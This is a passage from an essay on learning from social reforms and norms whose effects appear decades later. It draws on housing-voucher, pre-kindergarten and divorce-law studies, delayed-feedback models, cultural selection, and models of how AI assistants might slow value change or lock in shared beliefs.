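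The kibbutzim, which shared income equally, lost their most productive members to a surrounding economy that paid them more. A country that paid everyone equally would probably lose fewer people, because emigrating is harder than moving to the next town. But it might have more trouble with people who avoided work, because a government can't see who is working as neighbours in a community of 600 can. The record of the kibbutzim does not show which effect would be larger.

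In the case of communal sleeping, the harm may have depended on everyone taking part. Infants who spend nights in hospital do not usually become less securely attached, and van IJzendoorn and colleagues suggest this is because their parents see the separation as unusual and try to make up for it, often by sleeping in the child's room. In a kibbutz every child slept away from home, so even sensitive parents may not have thought there was anything to make up for. If this is right, a family trying the arrangement alone could have found it fairly harmless, and would have been wrong to recommend it to everyone else.

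## Reforms followed for decades, and verdicts that changed

A commune can only try out its rules on people who want to join. When a government changes a rule or offers a service to part of a population, researchers can compare those people with people the change did not reach. School, tax and death records also let them follow people who move away. Researchers have now followed several reforms long enough to check whether the early verdicts were right.

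### The case for treating reforms as trials

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the schools. Like Mill, he opposed plans to rebuild a whole society at once. A small reform does limited damage if it goes wrong, and its effects are easier to separate from those of other changes.

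Popper's argument was partly about time. Rebuilding a society takes many years and disrupts many lives, so the planners have to ignore complaints, including reasonable ones. By the time they finish, people may no longer share the original ideal. Popper's method of small reforms reduces these dangers, but it still works best when mistakes come to light soon.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell turned a similar idea into practical advice in "Reforms as Experiments" (1969). He wanted governments to try out programmes, find out whether they worked, and keep, change or drop them accordingly. He saw that politics got in the way, because officials who had promised that a reform would succeed could not risk an honest evaluation of it. Campbell suggested that they commit themselves to solving the problem instead, and say from the start that they will try something else if the first remedy fails.

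One of Campbell's examples was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut, which began after 324 people died on the state's roads in 1955. In 1956 the number fell to 284, and the governor claimed success. Campbell pointed out that the state had acted after an unusually bad year, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway. He advised looking at many years before and after a reform, and at neighbouring states. For programmes with more applicants than places, he recommended a lottery, because it makes winners and losers alike on average.

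A new policy can change the number of road deaths within a year. If another policy's results take twenty years to appear, the official who promised to change course will probably have left office by then.

### Housing vouchers in five cities

Moving to Opportunity used a lottery of the kind Campbell wanted. From 1994 to 1998 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enrolled 4,604 poor families with children. They lived in public or subsidised housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Some won a voucher towards private rent, which for the first year they could use only in neighbourhoods where fewer than 10 per cent of people were poor. Others won an ordinary voucher they could use anywhere, and a control group got none.

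*Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* (Kling, Liebman and Katz, 2007) found that, four to seven years after the lottery, the vouchers had substantially improved the mental health of adults and girls but had no significant effect on whether adults could support themselves. HUD's *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing*, a summary of the department's final evaluation, reports that after ten to fifteen years the researchers had detected no economic gains for adults or children.

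For the adults, the conclusion available in 2007 has held up. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to federal tax records up to 2012 and found that the vouchers made little or no difference to adults' earnings in any of the first ten years, even as the families' time in better neighbourhoods added up.

The verdict on the children changed when Chetty and his colleagues looked separately at those who were under 13 (eight on average) at the time of the lottery. By their mid-twenties, those whose families had won the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval about $330 to $2,920). Only 48 per cent of these families had used the voucher, so the estimated gain for children whose families did was $3,477 a year, or 31 per cent of what the control group earned.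 Children in the voucher group were also more likely to go to college. Those who were 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because the move cut them off from their friends.

Chetty and colleagues give three reasons why the earlier researchers missed the gain. The earlier researchers combined younger and older children, whose results roughly cancelled out. They also measured earnings between the ages of 16 and 21, but the gain for children who moved young appeared only after they finished their education and started work. Finally, in 2008, the last year the final evaluation covered, few of the younger children were old enough for researchers to study their adult earnings. An analysis restricted to those aged at least 24 would have had only 552 observations. Its estimated gain of $1,841 would have been slightly larger than the later figure,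 but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The evaluators' finding of "no detectable benefit" was wrong only if people read it as "no benefit", and four more years of data were enough to correct that mistake. But the children who moved young had shown no significant gains in education or behaviour as adolescents, so a careful observer would have had little reason to expect later benefits.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the age pattern, although researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group that seems to have benefited. Chetty and colleagues had predicted the pattern from a separate study of more than five million families who moved. They also simulated 5,000 random reassignments of the vouchers, and fewer than 1 per cent produced results as strong in any of the groups that researchers had studied. The reason age mattered is less clear, because the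 children who moved youngest also spent the longest in the new neighbourhood. Their later careers are still unknown, so the estimate that a child's lifetime earnings would rise by about $302,000 assumes that the 31 per cent gain lasts until retirement.

A later study supports the contrast between adults and children but not the importance of moving young. Between 1993 and 2010, a federal programme called HOPE VI demolished and rebuilt 262 run-down public housing developments. In *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) compared them with similar developments that were not rebuilt. Average household income among adults in the rebuilt neighbourhoods rose by 45 per cent relative to the others, but the whole increase came from better-off people moving in. The adults who had lived there before earned no more than they would have otherwise. Children who moved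 into the rebuilt public housing did benefit, earning 16 per cent more as adults than children in the comparison developments.

In this study, each year in a rebuilt development benefited an adolescent about twice as much as a child under 12. The two findings may be compatible. Teenagers in Moving to Opportunity who used a voucher moved to a very different neighbourhood, while most of the control group stayed closer to home. In the HOPE VI comparison, both groups of children had moved into public housing, so the disruption of moving would largely cancel out. If this is right, the 2016 result was accurate, but it did not show that teenagers cannot benefit from a better neighbourhood.

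A newer programme in Washington State, Creating Moves to Opportunity, helps families move to areas with good prospects for children. Miller and Verma (*Creating Moves to Opportunity*, 2026) plan to track the families' housing, parents' earnings and children's school performance for up to seven years. If the older trial is any guide, the children may have benefited even if the results at that stage are poor.

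### A pre-school year in Tennessee

Early results from Moving to Opportunity showed no gain, but later ones did. In a trial of Tennessee's free pre-kindergarten programme, which offers four-year-olds from poor families a year of school before kindergarten, an early gain turned into a loss. Some schools had more applicants than places, so they admitted children by lottery. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior Through Sixth Grade*, followed 2,990 children who had applied in 2009 and 2010.

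At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who attended were ahead in early reading, language and mathematics. The others caught up during kindergarten. From third to sixth grade, the children who had won a place did worse on the state's tests than those who had not, and the gap was widest in sixth grade, at about age twelve. They also broke school rules more often and were more likely to receive special education.

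The lottery makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much at the start, so the programme probably did cause the losses. The reason is less clear. The classes may have drilled four-year-olds in letters and numbers at the expense of play, or the later schools may have failed to build on what the children had learned. The study compared Tennessee's classes with whatever care the other children received, so its result doesn't contradict the Norwegian finding that nurseries were better for children than informal care.

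An evaluator who stopped at the end of the first year would have recommended expanding the Tennessee programme, while one who stopped seven years later, in sixth grade, would have recommended changing or closing it. The sixth-grade results may not be final either. The children in Moving to Opportunity showed no gain in adolescence but a large one in their twenties. The Tennessee children could also improve as adults, or their losses could persist.

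### Easier divorce

Divorce law is closer to a norm than vouchers and school places, which are services, because it sets out when people may end a marriage. In 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, signed a law that let either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Most other states passed similar laws over the next two decades. Before these reforms, someone who wanted a divorce usually needed the other spouse's agreement or proof of a fault such as adultery or cruelty.

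Stevenson and Wolfers (2003), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, note that people at the time saw the change in divorce law as a matter of legal procedure. Reformers were worried that couples who both wanted to part often invented adultery or abuse in court. The states changed their laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had already changed with those that had not, although the changes were not assigned at random.

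Even the effect on the number of divorces took decades to work out. In 1986 the economist Elizabeth Peters found that the new laws had made no difference. Another economist disputed this, and in 1998 Leora Friedberg concluded that the laws had raised the divorce rate permanently and accounted for about a sixth of its rise since the late 1960s. *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?* (Wolfers 2005) then found that divorces rose sharply after a state changed its law, but the effect disappeared after about a decade. Estimates for later years were too fragile to show whether the rate ended up slightly higher or slightly lower.

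The dispute was about how divorce rates would have changed without the reform. Friedberg's records began in 1968, only two years before California's law took effect. She fitted a trend line to each state's divorce rate to allow for slow social changes. In California the rate jumped in 1970 and then fell back, so the line sloped downwards and the actual rate looked permanently high by comparison. But the decline was part of the response to the reform, as unhappy couples who had been waiting for easier divorce finally got it. Wolfers added records going back to 1956, which showed no such decline before the law changed, and estimated the effect separately for each pair of years after the reform.

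Without records from before the reform, waiting longer would not have corrected the mistake. The need for such records can make it hard to learn from a new norm, because researchers may not think to measure the old way of life until it is gone.

### What easier divorce did for wives

Counting divorces does not show whether people were better off, so Stevenson and Wolfers (2006) looked for signs of extreme distress in marriage. Their estimates suggest that the reforms reduced suicide among women by 8 to 16 per cent, domestic violence by roughly 30 per cent, and the number of women murdered by their partners by about 10 per cent. They found no clear effect on suicide among men or on the number of men murdered by their partners.

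The researchers favour the explanation that the right to leave changes marriages that continue. An abused wife who can get a divorce without her husband's consent can threaten to leave, and he may then treat her better. The small rise in divorces could hardly have produced such a large fall in violence by itself. Suicide also fell steadily for almost twenty years, continuing long after the rise in divorces had faded. The researchers suggest that couples needed time to learn about the law and understand their new rights, and that family norms also changed slowly.

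The evidence is better for suicide than for violence. Death certificates recorded suicides every year from well before the reforms, and suicide among women showed no unusual trend before the law changed. But when the researchers allowed each state its own trend, the estimates became too imprecise to rule out that the reforms had no effect. For violence they had only two national surveys, from 1976 and 1985. Most of the reforming states had already changed their laws by 1976, so the surveys provided no true baseline. The number of women murdered by their partners may already have been falling in those states.

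### What it did to the children

In 2000 there was still almost no direct evidence on how the new laws had affected children. *Is Making Divorce Easier Bad for Children?* (Gruber 2000, published in a journal in 2004) used forty years of census records to compare adults who had grown up under the new laws with adults who had not. The first group was less educated, had lower family incomes, and tended to marry earlier and separate earlier. Women in this group were less likely to be in paid work, while men were slightly more likely. Even thirty years after California's reform the verdict was provisional, because Gruber cautioned that the final result would depend on how these early marriages turned out.

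Johnston, Jones and Pope (2025) studied divorce itself in *Divorce, Family Arrangements, and Children's Adult Outcomes*, using linked tax and census records for more than five million Americans born between 1988 and 1993. Because families that divorce differ from those that do not, the researchers compared siblings who had experienced the same divorce at different ages. A child who was three at the divorce spent more of childhood with divorced parents than a sibling who was twelve.

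The main estimates for children whose parents divorced before they were six are as follows.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an early divorce |
|---|---|
| Income at 25 | 9 per cent lower |
| Income at 27 | 13 per cent lower |
| Having a child as a teenager | 0.90 percentage points higher (73 per cent) |
| Death by age 25 | 0.39 percentage points higher (35 per cent) |
| Being in prison or jail at the 2010 census | 0.20 percentage points higher (43 per cent) |
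| Marriage and employment in the mid-twenties | No significant effect |

The loss of income grew between ages 25 and 27, so a study that stopped at 25 would have found a smaller loss from early divorce. Johnston and colleagues attribute 25 to 60 per cent of the effects to lower household income, poorer neighbourhoods and greater distance from one parent. Better child support might therefore prevent some of the harm without making divorce harder to get.

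The sibling comparison shows how children fare when they spend more years with divorced parents and fewer with parents who are still together, but not how they would have fared if an unhappy couple had stayed married, because the records do not identify such couples. Johnston and colleagues say that their work does not directly assess how easy the law should make divorce.

If easier divorce harmed children, as Gruber found, the two studies together suggest that it did so mostly in some way other than by breaking up their families. Wolfers estimates that the new laws raised the chance that a first marriage would end by only about half a percentage point. By a rough calculation, if each extra divorce reduced a child's later income by 13 per cent, the average loss across all children would be less than a tenth of one per cent, far too small to see in a census. The laws may instead have changed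 how parents behaved in marriages that lasted, or encouraged the next generation to marry younger. The reforming states may also have differed from the others in ways that the comparison missed.

### Different verdicts at different dates

Someone assessing the reforms in 1975 would mainly have seen a surge in divorces. By 1990 the surge had passed and fewer women were killing themselves, although nobody published this until the 2000s. The children were then only just old enough for researchers to see how they had done as adults, and the reforms appeared to have harmed them. These verdicts could all be accurate because they concern different people.

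The gains went largely to wives in bad marriages, and the apparent losses fell on people who had been children at the time. Deciding whether the change was worthwhile means weighing lives saved and violence prevented against lost schooling and income, and more years of data would not settle how to weigh them.

The table compares the verdicts by the dates or ages at which researchers could measure the outcomes, which were usually some years before publication.

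| Change and people affected | Adopted | First verdict | Later verdict | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers, adults | 1994–98 | No significant gain in earnings after 4 to 7 years | Still no gain by 2012 | About 10 |
| Housing vouchers, children under 13 | 1994–98 | No detectable economic gain by 2008 | Earnings 31 per cent higher by 2012 | 4 |
| Tennessee pre-kindergarten, children in the trial | 2009–10 | Ahead at the end of the first year | Behind in sixth grade | About 7 |
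| Easier divorce, number of divorces | From 1969 | Sharp rise in the first years | No clear effect after a decade | About 10 |
| Easier divorce, suicide among women | From 1969 | Small fall in the first years | Much larger fall | Almost 20 |
| Easier divorce, children once grown | From 1969 | No direct evidence | Less education and lower family income, reported in 2000 | 31 from the first law |

The first verdict held for the adults with vouchers. For suicide, it got the direction right but understated the size of the effect. It was misleading for the number of divorces and for both groups of children that had an early verdict. Six rows from three reforms cannot show how often early verdicts fail, especially since researchers write more about reversals than about results that hold. They suggest that early verdicts are more reliable for adults, whose earnings can be measured at once, than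 for children, who have no earnings yet.

### Programmes, laws and norms

All of these researchers measured the effects of a programme or a law, and drawing conclusions about a norm from those effects requires a further inference. HUD could give vouchers to some families and refuse others, but nobody can randomly assign families to live in a society that disapproves of divorce.

Laws and norms can also change at different speeds. According to *The Long-Term Effects of the Divorce Revolution*, the American divorce rate rose from 10.6 to 20.3 per thousand married women between 1965 and 1975. The rise began before California changed its law, and Wolfers finds that the new laws explain very little of the increase over the past half century. Most of it must have come from other changes, such as new attitudes to marriage or women's greater ability to support themselves. Comparing states leaves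 out changes that happened in all of them at once, so it could show that a law had little effect even if the norm behind it had a large one.

Wolfers suggests that easier divorce in the reforming states could also have made divorce less shameful in other states and encouraged judges there to interpret the old laws more generously. The comparison states would then have experienced some of the reforms' effects. Adjusting for the laws of neighbouring states barely changed the estimates, but this adjustment cannot account for a nationwide change in attitudes.

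These studies can still be evidence for or against a norm when its defenders rely on a prediction. People who opposed easier divorce because they expected a large and lasting rise in divorces were probably wrong about its effects, as were people who defended it by saying that children are unaffected when their parents separate. Neither finding shows how much a couple should put up with for their children's sake, and a study of children born around 1990 may not apply to those born around 1970, who had fewer classmates with divorced parents.

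Many norms, such as how strictly parents bring up a child or how often grown children visit, are not set by law, so they have no date of adoption. If such a norm changes in every state within the same few years, researchers can only compare outcomes before and after the change, as the governor of Connecticut did when he claimed that forty lives had been saved.

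## Mathematical models of learning when feedback is late

Long follow-ups of reforms have measured delays of up to about thirty years, but they cannot show how much harm such a delay would do if norms changed much faster than they do now. Mathematical models can show this under some strong assumptions. The strongest is that at any time there is a best norm for people to find.

### Correcting an error that people see 25 years late

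Suppose the norm is the number of hours a week that a small child should spend at nursery, and people learn how well a given number worked only 25 years later. The best number changes as jobs, homes and nurseries change. Call the speed of this change v, in hours per year. Each year people correct their norm by a fraction k of the error they observe, but the error they observe is τ years old, so τ is the feedback delay. If g(t) is the gap between the best norm and the actual one in year t, then

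dg/dt = v − k × g(t − τ)

The gap widens at the speed v at which the best norm moves, and narrows at a rate of k times its size τ years ago. The two effects balance when the gap equals v/k, so people who correct faster follow the best norm more closely, but they never catch up while it keeps moving.

The delay limits how fast they can correct. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the standard results for this kind of equation. They depend on k times τ:

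- Up to 1/e, or about 0.37 (e is the constant 2.718), the gap settles smoothly.
- Between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the gap swings above and below its final value, but the swings die away.
- Above π/2 the swings keep growing.

To avoid swings, people have to keep k, the share of the observed error they correct each year, at or below 1/(eτ), so the gap is at least e × v × τ. With a delay τ of 25 years, they can correct at most about 1.5 per cent of the error each year, and the gap is at least about 68 times v.

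If the best number of nursery hours falls by half an hour per decade, v is 0.05 and the gap is 3.4 hours a week, which many families would hardly notice. If it falls by five hours per decade, the gap is 34 hours, roughly the difference between full-time nursery and none. In both cases people live by the norm that was best 68 years earlier. The gap builds up gradually. If people start with the best norm, the faster change leaves them 12.5 hours behind after 25 years, when the first sign of an error arrives, and about 29 hours behind after 75 years.

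Correcting harder when the world changes faster can make people overshoot. To keep the gap at 3.4 hours in the faster case, they would have to correct about 15 per cent of the observed error each year, which makes k times τ about 3.7. Suppose the best number then drops once, by ten hours, and stays there. After 25 years, the results first show an error of ten hours, and people start cutting the norm by about 1.5 hours a year. The results go on showing the full ten hours for another 25 years, because they describe children who went to nursery before the first cut. By then people have cut about 37 hours instead of ten. *Oscillations and temporal signalling in cells* compares this kind of mistake to walking towards a mark on the ground and taking some time to notice that one has reached it. The walker crosses the mark, turns round and may cross it again.

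Correcting a little harder reduces the average gap, but people would have to put up with the swings. Just below the limit of π/2, the gap would eventually settle at about 16 times v, or eight hours in the faster case, but only after many swings, each taking about a century to complete.

*A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (Cattani, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model of society, whose variables include complexity, resilience and legitimacy. In this model, a society that would be stable if its variables affected one another immediately may become unstable when the effects are late enough. Nobody has measured most of these variables, so the model can't be used to estimate how long a delay would destabilise a real society.

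The nursery example also assumes that there is a best number of hours, which people may doubt. The model still applies if a range of numbers works about equally well. If that range extends five hours either side of the best number, a gap of 3.4 hours does no harm, but a gap of 34 hours still does. But if people disagree about which results are good, the same evidence will lead some to raise the number and others to lower it, and the equation will no longer describe what they do.

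### What a learner who could predict would gain

The people in this model waste information by reacting to each late result as if nobody had changed anything since. If they kept a record of their past norms, they could add the reported error to the norm of 25 years ago, work out what would have been best then, and adopt it. The gap would then be v times τ. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a page of course notes on control engineering, describes this result, following the target perfectly but late, as the best a controller can achieve when there is a delay.

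People who also knew how fast and in which direction the best norm was moving could correct for the last 25 years of change and have no gap.

| How people respond to late results | Gap after a long time | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reported error, avoiding swings | 68 × v | 3.4 hours | 34 hours |
| Work out what was best 25 years ago and adopt it | 25 × v | 1.25 hours | 12.5 hours |
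| Predict correctly what is best now | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers have used prediction in this way since 1957, when Otto Smith designed a controller that contains a model of the process it controls. According to *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022), engineers who have an accurate model of the process and the delay can usually design the rest of the controller as if there were no delay. Most unstable processes are an exception.

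Bhan, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Operators for Predictor Feedback Control of Nonlinear Delay Systems*, proved that under certain conditions the controller still brings the system close to its target when the prediction is slightly wrong. How close depends on the size of the prediction error. They demonstrated the method on a robot arm with five links.

Their mathematics also suggests why prediction gets harder as the delay gets longer. Let D be the delay and C a measure of how strongly the system responds to small differences. An error in a forecast's starting information can grow by a factor of up to e^(DC), or DC times that if DC is greater than one. If C were 0.1 per year, a value invented for this example, the upper limit would be about 1.6 for a delay of five years and about 30 for a delay of 25.

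The bigger difficulty is that nobody has equations for how nursery hours affect adult lives, whereas engineers know the laws that govern a robot arm. To write those equations, people would need the kind of results they are still waiting for. On Dewey's view, they would also have to predict how they will value those results after living with them.

### Several norms waiting for their results

So far we have assumed that people know which norm produced each result. If results take τ years to arrive and people adopt a new norm every r years, they go through τ/r norms before the results of the first one arrive. With a delay of 25 years, that is one norm if they change every 25 years, five if every five years, and ten if every two and a half years.

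Someone who grows up over those 25 years lives under all of the norms, so it is hard to attribute an outcome to any one of them. Suppose there are five norms, and each year under a norm has a fixed effect on how well people do as adults. To estimate the five effects, researchers need at least five groups of people who spent different numbers of years under each norm. They can compare people born in different years, but people born a year apart have had nearly the same upbringing, so the estimates will be imprecise.

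If the norms also affect one another's results, there are more effects to estimate. A norm about nurseries, for example, might do good only when a certain norm about schools follows it. Five norms have five separate effects and ten pairwise effects, or 15 in total, and ten norms have 55. Comparing places makes these effects easier to estimate, as it did in the studies of American divorce law, but only if the places do not all change at once.

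Even if people could always tell which norm had caused which result, they would learn more slowly when many results were outstanding. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies learners who make a series of choices and receive late feedback, labelled with the choice it concerns. It measures regret, which is how much less a learner gains in total than it would have gained by using the best single strategy throughout.

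Let R(n) be the upper limit on regret after n choices when feedback is prompt, and G the largest number of results outstanding at any time. For norms, G is about τ/r. The cost of delay depends on what people can assume about the world:

- If outcomes follow a fixed random pattern, regret is at most R(n) plus an amount proportional to G.
- If outcomes can follow any pattern at all, regret is at most (G + 1) × R(n/(G + 1)).

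When the pattern is fixed, a late result is still good evidence when it arrives, so the delay adds to the regret roughly once. But when there is no fixed pattern, the delay multiplies the regret. The formula comes from a method in which G + 1 copies of the learner take turns choosing. Each copy receives the result of its last choice before its next turn, but learns nothing from the other copies.

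With prompt feedback, the total regret after n choices, R(n), often grows with the square root of n. In that case, having G results outstanding multiplies regret by the square root of G + 1, which is about 2.4 for five results and 3.3 for ten. The learner also needs G + 1 times as many choices to reach the same average regret. If twenty choices would be enough with prompt feedback, a society with ten results outstanding would need 220. At one choice every two and a half years, that takes 550 years instead of 50.

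This is probably too pessimistic, since the formula allows for outcomes chosen to defeat the learner, which does not happen when parents learn from how their children's lives turn out. It is also an upper limit, and Joulani and colleagues do not know whether a better method could beat it when learners see only part of the relevant feedback. But it is too optimistic in another way, because it compares the learner with someone who keeps to the best single strategy. If conditions change a great deal, keeping any one norm for 550 years may turn out badly, and a learner with no regret would do just as badly.

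### Selection among cultures

Norms can also improve without anyone learning from results. If groups with harmful norms die out and their neighbours take over the land, norms that help groups survive will spread even if nobody knows why they work. The economist Robin Hanson argues that humanity has mainly relied on this process, and that norms now change too fast for it to correct them.

*Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares cultural change to driving. A driver stays on the road only if they can see the bends and turn the car faster than the road bends. People can soon tell whether a new way of fishing works, so techniques improve quickly. They take much longer to change norms about family, work or death and to judge the effects. In Hanson's view, humanity "sees" the road ahead mostly through selection among different cultures.

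Hanson gives the history in a second post, *Our Big Oops*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those whose norms served them badly. Their surroundings changed slowly, with the population doubling about every thousand years. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, activists press for large changes in norms, and elites everywhere share much the same culture. Cultures rarely die out, so selection now works mainly through differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

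Hanson's example is the Amish and the Haredim, strict religious communities whose numbers double about every twenty years. If a group of 300,000 kept growing at that rate for 300 years, it would have nearly ten billion members. By this measure, the feedback delay is about 300 years, far longer than any delay in the studies of reforms.

But people can also correct a norm by observing its effects, which can take only a generation or two. Kibbutz parents gave up communal sleeping partly because of what they had seen of its effects, and no kibbutz had to die out first. Weak selection therefore does not show that people have lost the ability to correct their norms. The loss of variety is more serious, because both selection and observation depend on it.

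Selection also favours whatever survives, which need not be good. Slavery, for example, lasted about two hundred years in the British Caribbean. Some people do not care whether their behaviour is adaptive. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through a long line of successors needs that line to last. This is a reason to care about survival, but it does not show that the surviving norms are good, and it has little force for people who care mainly about those alive now.

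*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to his 2024 talk, asks from whose point of view the drift is a problem. If the Amish replace today's liberal culture, selection is working as it should. The outcomes Hanson fears, including centuries of decline and a less liberal world, are bad by the standards of the culture that would be replaced.

 

The objection succeeds against anyone who treats selection as a neutral test of norms. Hanson could still answer that the people who made a mistake can't learn from a correction that takes centuries and replaces them.

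### Assistants that hold people to their old values

AI could change how quickly people correct their norms. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions:

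dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Experience draws the user towards E at rate w, while the assistant draws the user back towards its record at rate α. The assistant updates the record at rate λ, so the record lags behind the user.

If E moves at a steady speed v, the gap between the user and E settles at (v/w) × (1 + α/λ). When the assistant has no influence, α is zero and the gap is v/w, the same as v/k in the nursery example. The assistant's influence widens the gap, as a smaller k would. The gap is twice as large when α equals λ, as in the paper's default settings, and six times as large when α is five times λ.

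Users may not notice that their values and the assistant's record are both falling further behind. In the model, people decide how much to use the assistant by looking at the difference between the two, which settles at v/λ however strong the assistant's influence is. They therefore keep trusting the assistant as the lag grows, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

They also simulated sudden changes in E. After a very large one, users with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with an α of 0.5 stayed far from E and kept using their assistants heavily. Assistants that updated their records faster did much less harm. Another remedy in the paper is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever the user is far from E. But this requires measuring that distance, which nobody knows for decades when feedback is late. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely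 on proxy signals.

In the model, users are pulled toward the current best values immediately, with no feedback delay. With a delay, the assistants' drag might sometimes help. A society that corrects too strongly overshoots the best norm, and a lower k would reduce the swings. In a society that already corrects slowly, the drag would only widen the gap between its norms and the best norm.

The model also assumes that moving towards E is an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if, for example, conditions come to favour weaker protection of human rights, and that assistants that hold people to their old values could then protect those rights. Anyone who fears that norms will change before their results are known might also welcome assistants that slow the change.

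In one extension, E, the standard used to judge people, moves towards the values that most people hold. The gap is then smaller, but partly because the standard has moved.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions in which a group never reaches the right answer, rather than just reaching it late. In its model, people estimate an unknown number from repeated measurements that contain random errors, and they tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back to them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that person told the AI. They become more confident and tell the AI so, and the next report includes that added confidence.

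In one model, an AI and N − 1 people form estimates from measurements and from each other's beliefs. The AI gives weight a to each person's belief, and each person gives weight b to the AI's. Everyone's estimate approaches the truth if (N − 1) × a × b is at most 1, but the group gets stuck on a false belief if it is greater. Evidence from measurements builds up at a steady rate, but above this threshold confidence multiplies with every round, so early errors come to outweigh all later measurements. When the product was 1.1, all 15 simulated runs settled on a wrong answer.

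A group of 100 people crosses the threshold if a and b are both only just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note, however, that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among everyone, lock-in would require b to exceed 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than their own evidence.

The result depends on there being a true answer and on people failing to notice the repetition. Late feedback could worsen the problem, because beliefs could go through the loop many times before anyone had an outcome to measure.

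Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a language model, which also played an authority that summarised the group's opinions. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. Over repeated rounds, widely differing opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new evidence about the topic, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority.

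For evidence from real users, the researchers turned to WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The results were mixed:

- Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo.
- On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one, but one of the three results did not hold up well on other measures.
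- Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

A loss of variety is also much weaker than lock-in, because people whose ideas have become more alike may still change their minds when they see contrary evidence. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred.

A group can also settle on the wrong answer without counting any evidence twice. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between two methods, share their results and use whichever method looks better. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), groups in which everyone saw all the results decided faster than groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, but they chose the worse method more often. A well-connected group can drop the better method after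 a run of bad luck, and then nobody collects the evidence that would bring it back. In a less connected group, some scientists don't see the bad results and keep using the better method.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested this result with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, each trial yields little data and the two methods are almost equally good. On easier problems, sharing everything is faster and about as reliable.

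Norms with late results may often be hard problems in this sense, because few societies try each one and each trial takes decades. But people can share results and still get the benefit that Zollman found, provided some groups continue with a way of life after its early results look poor, as the first results for children did in the housing voucher trial.

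## Whether AI is bringing in norms before their results are known

In the nursery model, the gap between the best norm and the actual one grows in proportion to the speed of change. The claim that AI will speed up change is a forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, and that people and institutions would not learn any faster.

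### A century of technology in a decade

Their argument starts with human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power companies have for running models grows to about 2.5 times its previous level. Together, these trends allow companies to run about 25 times as many AI systems each year as the year before. If AI systems came to do as much research as all human researchers, and the trends continued, they would do about 25 times as much a year later.

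To show what the result might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The United States bombs Hiroshima three months after it starts the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. History might take a different course because people would still think, argue and learn at their usual rate, as if technology had developed at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the usual way for institutions to learn, by trial and error over human lifetimes, would be too slow.

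In the missile crisis, people had too little time to think, which is a different problem from having to wait for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help people think. But children would still take as long to grow up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, MacAskill says that an ideal trial of how early diet affects life expectancy would take 70 years, however clever the researchers were. A child who started nursery at the beginning of the accelerated decade would still be at school when it ended, and would later look for work in a world with a century's worth of new technology.

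MacAskill admits in the same interview that superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events, do not share many of his views. They tend to assume that long-run trends will continue. He replies that people who reasoned from the details did better on covid, solar power and AI, although he compared their records only informally.

### Faster technology and faster norms

A tenfold speedup in technology would lead people to adopt untested norms only if norms also changed faster or people made choices they could not later undo.

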